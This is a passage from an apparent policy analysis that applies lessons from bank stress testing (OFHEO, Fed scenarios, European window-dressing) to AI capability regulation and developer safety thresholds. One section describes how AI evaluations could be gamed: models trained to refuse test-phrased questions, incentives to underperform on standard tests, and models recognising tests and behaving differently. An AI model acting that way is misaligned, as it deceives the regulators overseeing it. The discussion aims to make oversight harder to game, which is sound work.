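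At that rate, a horizon measured six months ago is too low by a factor of about 3, and one measured a year ago by a factor of 10. The first British scenarios were roughly eighteen months old when they were published, which makes the factor 32. Even the replacement set opened with a four-month-old figure, and the horizon would have doubled in that time. METR had meanwhile tested a newer model and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

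Forecasts made this year have gone out of date almost as quickly. In January, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40. By early March a new model had reached 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered the forecast much too conservative. If the November figure of a working week, about 40 hours, is comparable, a regulator who had used the top fifth of that forecast as the severe path would have seen real models reach it before the end of the year.

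### What a time horizon does and does not show

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone. A model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers a computer can score, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may not be able to do other jobs that take a person 12 hours. The people who set the times were new to each task, so the figure is closer to 12 hours of a new contractor's work than to 12 hours from an employee who knows the system.

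The 50 percent success rate is an average too. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks around that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator worried about a particular attack needs to know which of these groups it belongs to.

The rate at which the horizons double is more certain than the horizons themselves. According to Cotra, the 12-hour estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, the horizon had been doubling every 3.6 months since March 2024, and if it was 66, every 2.3 months. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found much the same in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which looked at the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version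 of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So a regulator can say with some confidence how quickly its starting figure is going out of date, even if it isn't sure the figure was right.

Some doublings of the time horizon, however, represent less progress than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so a model that could do the short ones could do most of the others. Nearly three of the seven and a half doublings after March 2024 lie in that range, so the early doublings were easier than they look. This objection applies less to the later doublings, from half an hour to 12 hours.

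More seriously, progress on tasks that a computer can score may not carry over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Newer models have improved at this, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" now. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that horizons extrapolated from Epoch index scores, at an 80 percent success rate, are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI found on its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's internal ones.

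Naam compares tidy test problems with messy office work, so we should expect a large gap, though perhaps not one of that size. How useful a measurement is to a regulator depends on which kind of work the feared harm resembles. METR's tasks are a fair guide to breaking into a network, because an intruder finds out at once whether each step has worked. They are a poor guide to how well a model could plan a research program, so a scenario about automated research should start from a different measurement.

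### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

A regulator with up-to-date figures can still get the wrong answer if its model of how those figures lead to losses is old. The most costly example is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee American home loans. Together they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt in mid-2008.

In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and told it to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions in housing and interest rates, plus another 30 percent for other risks. OFHEO took almost a decade to write the rule, which came into force in 2002. Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that a company meeting the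 standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters in which it applied. In September 2008, about two months after the last of these quarters, the government took them over, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), the Federal Reserve economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt part of OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The part they rebuilt covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the source of most of the losses. OFHEO had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how often borrowers default. It updated the test's loan data every quarter but never re-estimated the relationship between those data and defaults, although lending practices had changed a great deal. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to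 five times as often as the test predicted.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall 11 percent from their peak, following their path in one southern region between 1984 and 1993, but national prices actually fell almost 18 percent. Worse, prices in the scenario rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are at increasing risk of default.

Frame and colleagues reran the test with each of these faults corrected. They re-estimated the default model every quarter and added information, such as credit scores, that mortgage researchers were already using. The table shows when projected losses would have exceeded 0.45 percent of the guaranteed loans, the minimum capital that the law required anyway.

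| | With OFHEO's house prices | With the actual fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original default model | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Improved default model | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The original test gave its warning in the quarter when the companies failed. A harsher path for house prices would have produced the warning three quarters earlier, and the better default model five quarters earlier. OFHEO could not have known in 2005 how far prices would fall, but it could have re-estimated the default model at any time. Frame and colleagues are right to resist blaming the failure on a scenario that was not severe enough, since the burden of a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might outweigh the benefit.

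Even the improved test showed both companies to be sound for most of the housing boom, because it covered only loans they already held or guaranteed. More than half of their loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans, saying that any assumption about them would be "inherently speculative".

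People make the same objection to tests based on projected AI capabilities, and it has some merit. But leaving out future loans also meant assuming that the companies would make no new ones, which everybody knew was false. A regulator that tests only existing models similarly assumes that developers will train no more.

### Why OFHEO did not update the test

The 1992 law required OFHEO to take public comment on the stress test, to publish it, and to make it specific enough for anyone with the right data to run it. OFHEO read this last requirement strictly and published every equation and parameter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the test "can't be a black box", because the companies needed to anticipate their requirements and investors needed to check them.

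Those are good reasons, but from then on, using a new estimate of how borrowers behave required a new regulation. OFHEO would have had to propose the change, take comments, clear it with other agencies and republish the whole rule.

It would also have had to face Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which together spent more than $170 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. In 2005, after it investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget barred it from spending the money until its director was replaced.

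It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the procedure and how much to politics. The procedure did not make changes impossible, since OFHEO issued technical amendments in December 2006. A bolder agency might have updated the test under the same law. Still, each update gave two powerful companies an opportunity to fight, which OFHEO could avoid by leaving the test alone.

### The rate rise that the 2022 scenarios left out

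The Federal Reserve writes new stress scenarios every year, but none of its 2022 scenarios included anything like the rise in interest rates that began that year. Between early 2022 and May 2023, the Fed raised its main rate by five percentage points. When rates rise, older bonds lose value. For example, a ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5 percent a year is worth only about $76 if new bonds pay 4.5 percent. The rate increases brought down Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, in one of the largest bank failures in American history.

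Silicon Valley Bank was not subject to the annual stress test before it failed, but critics argue that the scenarios would not have revealed the bank's weakness even if it had been. Hrung and Rothenberg (2023), in *Comparative stress testing in the U.S. and Switzerland*, trace this to the Federal Reserve's practice of building each scenario around unemployment, which almost always leads to low interest rates.

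Hrung and Rothenberg, who work for the American Bankers Association, defend this as plausible. They calculate that since 1948 the correlation between changes in unemployment and changes in the three-month Treasury rate has been −0.10, or −0.20 if the years after 2008 are excluded. These correlations seem too weak to support their defense. If both changes followed a bell curve centered on zero, rates would still rise about 47 percent of the time when unemployment rose with a correlation of −0.10, and 44 percent of the time with −0.20. The relationship may well be stronger in deep recessions, when central banks usually cut rates, but these correlations don't show that.

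The method itself caused this omission, so newer data could not have fixed it. The method worked well enough while interest rates were very low, but it became dangerous when they rose.

An AI regulator that begins every scenario with the Epoch index would have a similar blind spot, however often it updated the score. Hrung and Rothenberg suggest that the Federal Reserve sometimes begin with another variable, such as inflation. An AI regulator might begin with the cost of running a model of a given ability. If that cost fell by 99 percent in a year, many more people could afford to misuse the model, even if the best score on the index stayed the same.

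### Four ways to keep a scenario current

A regulator can review its scenario on fixed dates, revise it when some indicator moves, define it relative to the best current model, or give it an expiry date. Frequent changes are difficult because public comment takes months and is often how a regulator learns of its mistakes. They also make results harder to compare. Developers' results are comparable only if the developers faced the same scenario, and a regulator needs some continuity from year to year to tell whether safeguards are improving.

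| Remedy | Public comment | Comparable results |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | Fits easily into the schedule | Yes within a year, less so between years |
| Revision when an indicator moves | Too slow unless the regulator settles the method beforehand | No, if developers take the test before and after a change |
| Path relative to the best current model | Needed once, for the formula | Yes between developers tested together, no between years |
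| Expiry date | A deadline may cut it short | Depends on what replaces the scenario |

Suppose the regulator reviews its scenario every year and needs six months for drafting and comment. The starting figures are then six months old when the scenario takes effect and eighteen months old when the next one replaces it. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the real figure is 3 times the assumed one at the start of that year and 32 times at the end. The regulator could reduce this error by updating its draft late, as the Federal Reserve does. If it filled in the latest scores the week before the scenario took effect, they would never be more than about a year old, but the assumed figure could still be too low by a factor of 10. The main strength of a yearly review is that it gives the regulator a regular chance to re-estimate cause and effect, which OFHEO never did. The regulator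 could, for instance, repeat the tests that link index scores to successful attacks.

A trigger would deal with surprises between reviews. In the scenario that begins at 174, the baseline path reaches 181 by May 2027 and the severe path reaches 188. The regulator could promise to issue new figures if the best score is more than 5 points above the baseline, or above 186 in May. A much smaller margin would cause false alarms, since Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points in a single release. The indicator can also stop working when the regulator needs it most. METR's tasks stopped giving reliable results above 16 hours just as the best models were getting there. A score that has reached its ceiling will never set off a trigger, so reaching the ceiling should count as a trigger too. A serious incident of a kind that no scenario covers should also count, because it is the only one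 of these signals likely to expose a missing danger.

Defining the path relative to the best current model, say as 28 points above it, keeps the starting point current without revision. OFHEO's test defined its interest-rate scenarios as moves up or down from the recent average, so they updated every quarter, but this didn't correct the test's old model of mortgage defaults. A relative path also means that the standard can rise while a developer is working to meet it. On the present trend, a developer that spent nine months building a safeguard against a model at 202 would find that the standard had risen to about 212 by the time it finished. The regulator would therefore have to lock in the figure when the work begins.

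Results from different years would also be hard to compare, because catching 90 of 100 attacks by a model at 216 is harder than catching 90 by a model at 202. Developers could repeat the previous year's test alongside the new one, at some extra cost, so that anyone could see whether their safeguards had improved.

An expiry date is meant to prevent neglect. OFHEO could leave its default model unchanged for six years without breaking any rule, whereas a scenario that expires after eighteen months forces somebody to act. But if the requirements expire too, developers gain from every month they can delay the replacement, and large companies are good at causing delay. It would be safer to keep the old requirements in force and tighten them each quarter until the new scenario is ready, so that developers have a reason to want the regulator to finish. This is a little unfair to developers when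 the regulator causes the delay, so the increases should be small.

These remedies work best in combination, because some parts of a scenario go out of date much faster than others. The British office could keep most of its questions for three years but had to rewrite all of its evidence. A regulator could take full public comment every two or three years on the longer-lasting parts, such as which harms to cover, how to choose the severity, and what triggers a revision. It could re-estimate cause and effect every year, with a shorter comment period, and update the starting figures by a published formula with no comment at all. OFHEO put everything into one regulation, so the estimates that went out of date fastest were as hard to change as its basic principles.

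The drawback is that people would comment on a formula before seeing its results. Eventually it would produce a figure that made no sense, and the regulator would need the power to overrule that figure and explain why publicly. Developers would certainly lobby the regulator to use that power, but they would be arguing over one figure rather than the whole test.

Dangers that a scenario leaves out need separate treatment. In 2022 the Federal Reserve had a new scenario, current data and a published method, and it still missed the danger of a sharp rise in interest rates. A regulator could look for such dangers by running one exploratory scenario a year, starting with a different variable each time. If the Federal Reserve had tested a sharp rise in rates this way in 2021, the exercise would not have changed any bank's capital requirement, but it would have shown supervisors which banks stood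 to lose most on their bonds. It would have included Silicon Valley Bank only if it had covered banks outside the annual test.

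## How regulated firms game stress tests

Firms change what they do once they know how the regulator will judge them, so even an up-to-date scenario can give a misleading result. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had OFHEO's equations and could work out how any mortgage would affect their capital requirement before they bought it. A company can use that knowledge to become safer or to seek out risks that the equations miss.

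Gaming a stress test means improving the result without a matching fall in the underlying risk. A firm can do this without lying or breaking a rule. It may even act in good faith, if its managers assume that whatever lowers the requirement also lowers the risk.

### A bank that sells its riskiest loans

The invented bank from earlier has $60 billion of corporate loans, on which the test projects a $5 billion loss. Its stress capital buffer is 3.5 percent. Suppose it sells $12 billion of those loans and buys Treasury securities with the money. Its risk-weighted assets fall from $100 billion to $88 billion, which raises its capital ratio from 12 percent to 13.6 percent. The projected loss on corporate loans falls to $4 billion. If the bank's income stays the same, its capital ratio drops by about 2.3 percentage points in the scenario instead of 3, and its buffer falls to about 2.8 percent.

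Whether the bank has gamed the test depends on what it does next.

| What the bank does next | What happens to the risk | Gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the Treasury securities | It falls, as the test result suggests | No |
| Buys the loans back in January, after the regulator has taken its figures | It returns to where it was | Yes |
| Swaps the securities for long-term ones, which lose value when interest rates rise | It changes form, and a scenario with falling rates cannot detect it | Mostly |
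| Lends the buyer the money to pay for the loans | Some of it comes back if the buyer cannot repay | Partly |

A bank that keeps the Treasury securities has adapted honestly, even if it acted only to get a smaller buffer. One purpose of the test is to make banks more cautious about risky loans. The change can still hurt others, such as the businesses that would have received the loans. The Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?* reports that the banks most affected by the tests cut their credit to small businesses. Total credit to small businesses did not fall, presumably because other lenders took over.

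Even when banks adapt to the test honestly, they can also create a danger that no single bank's result would show. *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025) found that the largest US banks' portfolios have grown more alike since 2012, as the banks cut back on loans that cause large losses in the test. Each bank may be safer by itself, but a shock that the scenario leaves out could then hit all of them at once. *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017) reaches a similar result in theory. A regulator with imperfect information will sometimes label a sound bank risky, so banks protect themselves by holding whatever the regulator considers safe.

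### What European banks do before the test

Gaming is hard to prove because nobody observes the underlying risk directly. A regulator that had a better measure of risk than its stress test would use that measure in the test. One indirect sign of gaming is an improvement that appears just before a test and fades soon afterward.

The European Union's stress tests give banks a good opportunity for window-dressing, which means making their accounts look stronger before a test. The authorities publish the method in November and the scenario in late January, but the test uses each bank's balance sheet from December 31. Banks therefore have several weeks after learning the method to adjust their balance sheets.

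*Gaming the Test?* (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025) matches each of 79 banks in the 2021 test and 95 in the 2023 test with a similar bank that took no part, and compares how the two groups changed from quarter to quarter. In the last quarter before the test, capital ratios rose by 0.2 percentage points more at the tested banks. The gain faded before the test ended.

Most banks had little to do with this. Those that later scored in the bottom 25 percent had raised their ratios by about 2 percentage points, starting two quarters beforehand, while those in the top 25 percent had made no significant change. A 2-point increase is large, since the minimum buffer for an American bank is 2.5 percent.

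The worst-scoring banks cut their risk-weighted assets by about 5 percent and left their capital roughly unchanged. Tested banks had an average capital ratio of about 18 percent, and a 5 percent cut in risk-weighted assets would raise that to just under 19 percent, only half of the 2-point rise. Because these figures do not quite match, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Tested banks also let their liquidity coverage ratio fall by about 30 percent. This ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with what it might have to pay out in a month of trouble. The stress test concentrates on capital, so banks may have weakened their liquidity to improve the capital measures that examiners would look at.

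Even after matching, the typical tested bank was about 20 times as large as its partner, and large banks have other reasons to adjust their accounts in December. Barbieri and colleagues checked for ordinary year-end adjustments and found that the changes before a stress test went beyond them. They also cite Cornett and colleagues, who had earlier found similar behavior around the Federal Reserve's tests.

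The banks that did the most window-dressing scored worst, probably because they expected to score badly. Six of the 12 banks in the worst-scoring quarter of the group in 2021 were there again in 2023. Window-dressing may have improved their scores without lifting them out of the bottom group. The test still identified the weak banks, but it may have understated how weak they were.

### When banks run the models themselves

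The Federal Reserve runs banks' data through its own models. In the EU-wide test, each bank projects its losses with its own models, and supervisors review the results. The ECB (2019), which reviews the euro area's largest banks, published an article arguing that the EU approach may be prone to gaming because banks want to look resilient.

Changing models can greatly reduce a bank's projected losses. VoxEU's *How EU banks modelled their stress away* compares the 2014 and 2016 tests and estimates that projected credit losses in 2016 would have been about 28 percent higher if banks had kept their 2014 models. At the ten banks that gained most, the reduction in projected losses averaged 15 percent of their capital.

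Some of this may have been honest, since banks had two more years of data and a new model can be better than the old one. But honest improvements should sometimes raise projected losses, so it is suspicious that the overall effect favored the banks so strongly. Banks had an incentive to project lower losses even though the 2016 test had no pass mark.

Banks also use their own models to calculate risk weights, which determine their capital ratios even outside stress tests. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, the economists Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German loan records and found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially where they gained most from doing so. Concern about such models led the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, to agree on an output floor in 2017. Under the floor, banks may still use their own models, but they must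 report risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give.

Suppose a bank has $8 billion of capital. Its risk-weighted assets are $100 billion under the standard formulas and $60 billion under its own models.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formulas | $100 billion | 8 percent |
| The bank's own models | $60 billion | 13.3 percent |
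| The bank's own models with the output floor | $72.5 billion | 11 percent |

The output floor limits what a bank can gain from a model that underestimates risk, and the regulator does not have to prove that anyone cheated. It also penalizes a bank whose loans really are as safe as its model estimates. Once a bank is at the floor, replacing a safe loan with a riskier one may not raise its capital requirement if the standard formula treats the two alike.

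### Results that banks can predict

A bank can predict its stress test results without seeing the regulator's model if the results hardly change from year to year. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) examined 18 banks that took part in the 2012, 2013 and 2014 tests. The correlation between projected loan losses was 0.96 for 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 for 2013 and 2014, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

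Much of this correlation reflects size, because a bank with ten times as many loans will lose roughly ten times as much every year. The correlation was weaker for loss rates, which are losses divided by the value of the loans. Across all types of loan, it rose from 0.58 to 0.74, or from 0.84 to 0.90 without one extreme figure from Goldman Sachs. Loss rates were therefore less predictable than total losses, but they were becoming more predictable.

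The Federal Reserve's two severe scenarios in 2014 were nearly the same test. Each specified 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so they could have differed in many ways. Yet at a typical bank, losses on every type of loan were larger in the harsher scenario by about the same proportion. Bank of America's losses were a little more than 25 percent larger. Investors also seem to have learned little from the results, since Glasserman and Tangirala found no significant link between a bank's projected loss rate and its share price the next day.

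Results can be predictable without gaming, because a bank's losses should stay much the same if its loans and the scenario do. The danger is that banks will learn to pass one particular test and take on new risks that are harder to detect. Secrecy did not keep the results from being predictable. *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (2022) reports that the Federal Reserve still did not disclose the details of its models to banks or the public.

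### How much gaming there has been

Some people who recommend bank stress tests as a template for AI think banks have not substantially gamed them. The American record gives this view some support. *Bank Stress Testing* finds no evidence that lobbying or connections with regulators led to leniency in the quantitative part of the tests. It also finds that large trading banks failed more often than others, despite making more cautious capital plans. According to the Federal Reserve, the banks it tests have more than doubled their capital ratios since 2009 and added over $1 trillion of common equity. Window-dressing cannot explain an increase that large and lasting.

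The claim looks wrong for Europe. The weakest banks raised their ratios by about 2 points just before the tests, and changes in banks' own models removed more than a fifth of projected losses in 2016. The most likely reason for the contrast is that European banks run the models themselves. Barbieri and colleagues also found that European banks' portfolios became 1 to 2 percent less similar around the tests, perhaps because banks that run their own models do not all face a single model that rewards the same assets.

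The American evidence also can't rule out the kind of gaming that Glasserman and Tangirala warn about. If banks have moved into risks that the test does not measure, their test results will look good until one of those risks materializes.

### What secrecy prevents and what it costs

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, the economists Leitner and Williams show that hiding a regulator's stress test model from banks can be worse than revealing it, because secrecy discourages useful lending as well as gaming.

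In a simplified example, a bank is considering ten kinds of loan. Each would earn it $10 million, and failing the test would cost it $40 million. Six are sound and four are dangerous, but the regulator's model detects only three of the dangerous ones. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank makes the six sound kinds and the one dangerous kind that the model misses.

Now suppose that the regulator keeps the model secret and the bank can tell which loans are dangerous. The bank knows that the model detects most of them but not which one it misses, so it avoids all four dangerous loans, as the regulator wants.

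The result changes if the bank has no idea how the model will treat any particular loan. Each kind of loan then has a 3 in 10 chance of making the bank fail the test, at an expected cost of $12 million. This is more than the $10 million the bank would earn, so it makes none of the loans, and six groups of sound borrowers get no loans. If lending to each group is worth $20 million to the public, secrecy has cost $120 million. Publishing the model would be better unless the undetected loans did more than $120 million of damage.

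The Federal Reserve's old policy may have combined some of the drawbacks of secrecy and disclosure. A bank could tell from last year's results roughly how its existing loans would do, but it had much less information about how a new kind of loan would do. To that extent, secrecy would have discouraged new kinds of lending more than it discouraged gaming.

### The fight over the Federal Reserve's models

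Large banks have long wanted to see the Federal Reserve's stress test models. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the biggest American banks, argues that the public should know the Federal Reserve's modeling assumptions because different assumptions can produce significantly different results. This complaint is reasonable when the results determine how much a bank may pay its shareholders.

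On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve said it would propose opening its models and scenarios to public comment. The next day, the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio. They argued that the models and scenarios in effect set binding requirements, and that the law entitles the public to comment on such requirements before they take effect.

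In October 2025, the Federal Reserve followed with a detailed proposal to publish full documentation of its models every year, invite comments on any material change to them, and publish each year's scenarios for comment before using them. It said this would help banks see how much capital a line of business requires and plan further ahead. The same information would also let banks see which risks require no capital.

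The advocacy group Better Markets (2025) wrote that the Federal Reserve had already "systematically and structurally weakened" the tests over time. The Federal Reserve nonetheless adopted final rules in September 2026 that largely match the proposals, according to 鲍's report in the Chinese financial press. Campbell reported that it will now ask for public comment on its scenarios every year, which is part of what the banks sued for.

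The proposal also asked whether the Federal Reserve should go further and write the models into its regulations. That could make them as hard to update as OFHEO's. Publishing the models yearly and taking comments on material changes is more flexible, but it still gives banks a regular chance to object to anything that would raise their requirements.

How much disclosure helps banks game the test will depend partly on timing. If banks know the model and the scenario before the date the Federal Reserve takes their figures, they can rearrange their balance sheets, as some European banks did. If the Federal Reserve takes the figures first, banks can still choose their long-term business with the model in mind, but it is too late to rearrange their balance sheets for that test.

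### Where AI developers could influence a test

Gaming is also hard to separate from honest adaptation in AI. Suppose a developer removes material about hacking from its training data, and its next model does worse on a hacking test. If the model is less able to attack a network, the developer has adapted honestly, though the model may also be less useful to people who defend networks. If the developer has only trained the model to refuse questions phrased like those in the test, it has gamed the test. If someone who stole the model could restore the missing ability with a few days of further training, the case is closer to that of the bank that lends its buyer the money.

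A developer could influence the scenario, the forecast behind it, the measurement of the model, and the wording of the threshold.

A developer would try to influence the scenario by commenting on drafts and supplying experts. If it has strong defenses against hackers but has done little about biological weapons, it will recommend a scenario about hackers. A rich company might prefer a severe scenario to a mild one if the required safeguards would cost it 1 percent of its revenue and a smaller rival 20 percent.

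The forecast is a more serious problem for AI regulators than for bank regulators, because anyone can look up the unemployment rate, but only the developer knows how its unreleased models perform, how much computing it has reserved and how well its latest training methods work. If the best public score on the Epoch index is 174 and one developer has an internal model at 181, a regulator that starts its scenario from 174 is already six months behind, based on the recent trend of 14 points a year. Developers can also share evidence with an evaluator and redact the most useful parts before publication, as Anthropic did with METR.

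Developers have a reason to talk up progress because they need investors. If a company tells investors that its next model will transform the economy but tells the regulator that progress is slowing, the regulator can at least ask about the inconsistency.

Measurement offers the most opportunities for gaming, because whoever runs the test makes dozens of small decisions. If a model has a 20 percent chance of completing an attack on each attempt, a developer could accurately report a 20 percent success rate for one attempt or an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A developer could also test a model in March and connect it to better tools in April, the equivalent of selling loans in December and buying them back in January. A company could raise an effort-based score, such as Mehta's count of red-team hours, by keeping its testers on easy targets. Models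 also often recognize tests and may behave differently in them than in ordinary use.

The wording of the threshold matters most when a model is close to it. A rule might apply to models that can break into a corporate network "without human help". A developer could report that the model had not acted alone because an employee had clicked "approve" after each step. Some developers also set thresholds in safety policies that they write themselves and can reword.

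Of the four, measurement most resembles the European bank tests, where results shifted most in the firms' favor. The forecast may be harder to protect, because a regulator can repeat a test but cannot easily discover a model it has never heard of.

### Making gaming harder

A regulator could publish the general scenario but hide the details. It might announce that developers must catch 90 of 100 disguised attacks, prepare ten sets of attacks, and choose two at random on the day of the test. This keeps most of the benefit of secrecy with fewer drawbacks than hiding the whole test, because developers would know what standard to build for and would have less reason to hold back a useful product out of uncertainty. The sets would have to contain different kinds of attacks, since ten versions of the same attack at slightly different strengths would repeat the mistake of the Federal Reserve's two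 scenarios in 2014. The regulator would also have to keep writing new sets, because each one becomes less useful once a developer has seen it.

Hidden attacks don't address the problem of relying on a developer's own measurements. The output floor is a better guide for that. Suppose a standard test gives a model a 40 percent chance of completing an attack, and the developer's own, more detailed evaluation puts it at 10 percent. With a floor set at 72.5 percent of the standard result, the regulator would use 29 percent. The developer could still benefit from showing that its model was safer than the standard test suggested, but only down to the floor. The floor works only as long as the standard test does, and developers would have a strong reason to train their models to do badly on that test. The 72.5 percent figure has no special meaning for AI, so a regulator would have to choose its own.

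Outside auditors could check things that neither of these covers, such as whether the developer has an internal model that its forecast leaves out. They would need the developer's records of every evaluation, including those it chose not to report. It also matters who pays the auditors. Before the 2008 crisis, companies paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Supervisors in the European tests examine banks' projections closely, yet the ECB article still described the method as open to gaming, which is a reason not to rely on review alone.

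Penalties for misreporting must be large enough to deter developers even when they are likely to escape detection. If hiding a strong test result lets a developer put off $100 million of work on protecting its weights, and the regulator would discover the deception one time in five, the fine must exceed $500 million for the expected penalty to be larger than the cost put off. Protecting employees who expose false figures would help by raising the chance of discovery, which lowers the fine needed. If that chance were one in two, the fine would have to exceed only $200 million.

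Penalties for misreporting apply only to false statements. A developer that allowed its model one attempt and accurately reported the result has not misreported anything, so the regulator would have to specify the number of attempts and the tools in advance. Heavy fines may also make developers reluctant to run tests that could produce bad results, because a company that never ran a test has no result to hide. The regulator would therefore have to require the tests and set their dates.

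## How developers' capability thresholds handle uncertain trajectories

Some laws now impose duties on developers, but developers' own safety policies contain the most detailed attempts to decide what a company should do when it can't tell how capable its models are or soon will be.

### Four ways to trigger a safeguard

A developer can start work on a safeguard when it observes a dangerous ability, when a model reaches a lower warning level, when it expects the ability to arrive, or when it can no longer rule the ability out.

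| Device | What triggers the safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observed threshold | Evaluators find the ability in a model | Work may start too late |
| Early-warning threshold | A model reaches a lower level | Somebody has to know how much lower to set it |
| Expected threshold | The developer forecasts the ability | The forecast may be wrong or self-serving |
| Precaution | The developer cannot rule the ability out | The danger may not exist |

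Most thresholds depend on observed capabilities. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers models "with the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that OpenAI tests whether its models reach levels it calls High and Critical. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

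Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) to give early warning. That year, the company announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for hacking but had not reached the CCL. For the newer Gemini 4 Argon, Google lists the levels for automating and accelerating AI research as "CCL not reached". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates a roughly 30 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report a crossing by late 2027.

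Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for an early-warning margin, a sixfold buffer between the models the company tested and the dangerous level. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the methods. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged on its policy page that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the fixed number with informal estimates. The hypothetical 24-point margin described earlier depends on the same kind of prediction, so a regulator using it would need a more reliable prediction method than Anthropic had.

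Developers can avoid having to predict a model's capabilities by applying safeguards before they are sure it has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. OpenAI had done something similar in July 2025, when it applied its High-level biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the product needed them. Precaution is easiest to justify when the safeguard burdens the developer as little as a report does. If a company had to withhold a product every time it could not rule out a threshold, it would soon start ruling thresholds out too readily.

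The expected threshold is the device closest to a stress scenario, because it lets a developer act on a projected capability. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research works this way, and in November 2026 the company became its first test case.

### What Anthropic's research threshold measures

Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI research, so that every other dangerous ability arrives before anyone is prepared for it. An earlier Anthropic policy set the threshold at a model that could replace an entry-level remote researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The company split these into two thresholds in 2025 and has since revised the definition of acceleration several times.

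| Version | Change to the definition |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling refers to overall AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI help that merely keeps progress from slowing does not count |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined the threshold by what one model could do. Under version 3.4, there are two ways to meet it. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation. The test for acceleration has three conditions:

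- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities. It compares this rate both with what it would expect without much AI help and with the fastest progress it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

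The July revision covers the case where AI assistance offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain on a capability index from 14 points to 7, but AI assistance keeps it at 14. AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it, but models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the factors slowing progress might continue to offset the help from AI. This is a reasonable way to define runaway progress but a poor basis for preparation, because if the shortage ended, the yearly gain could jump to 28 points without any warning from the threshold.

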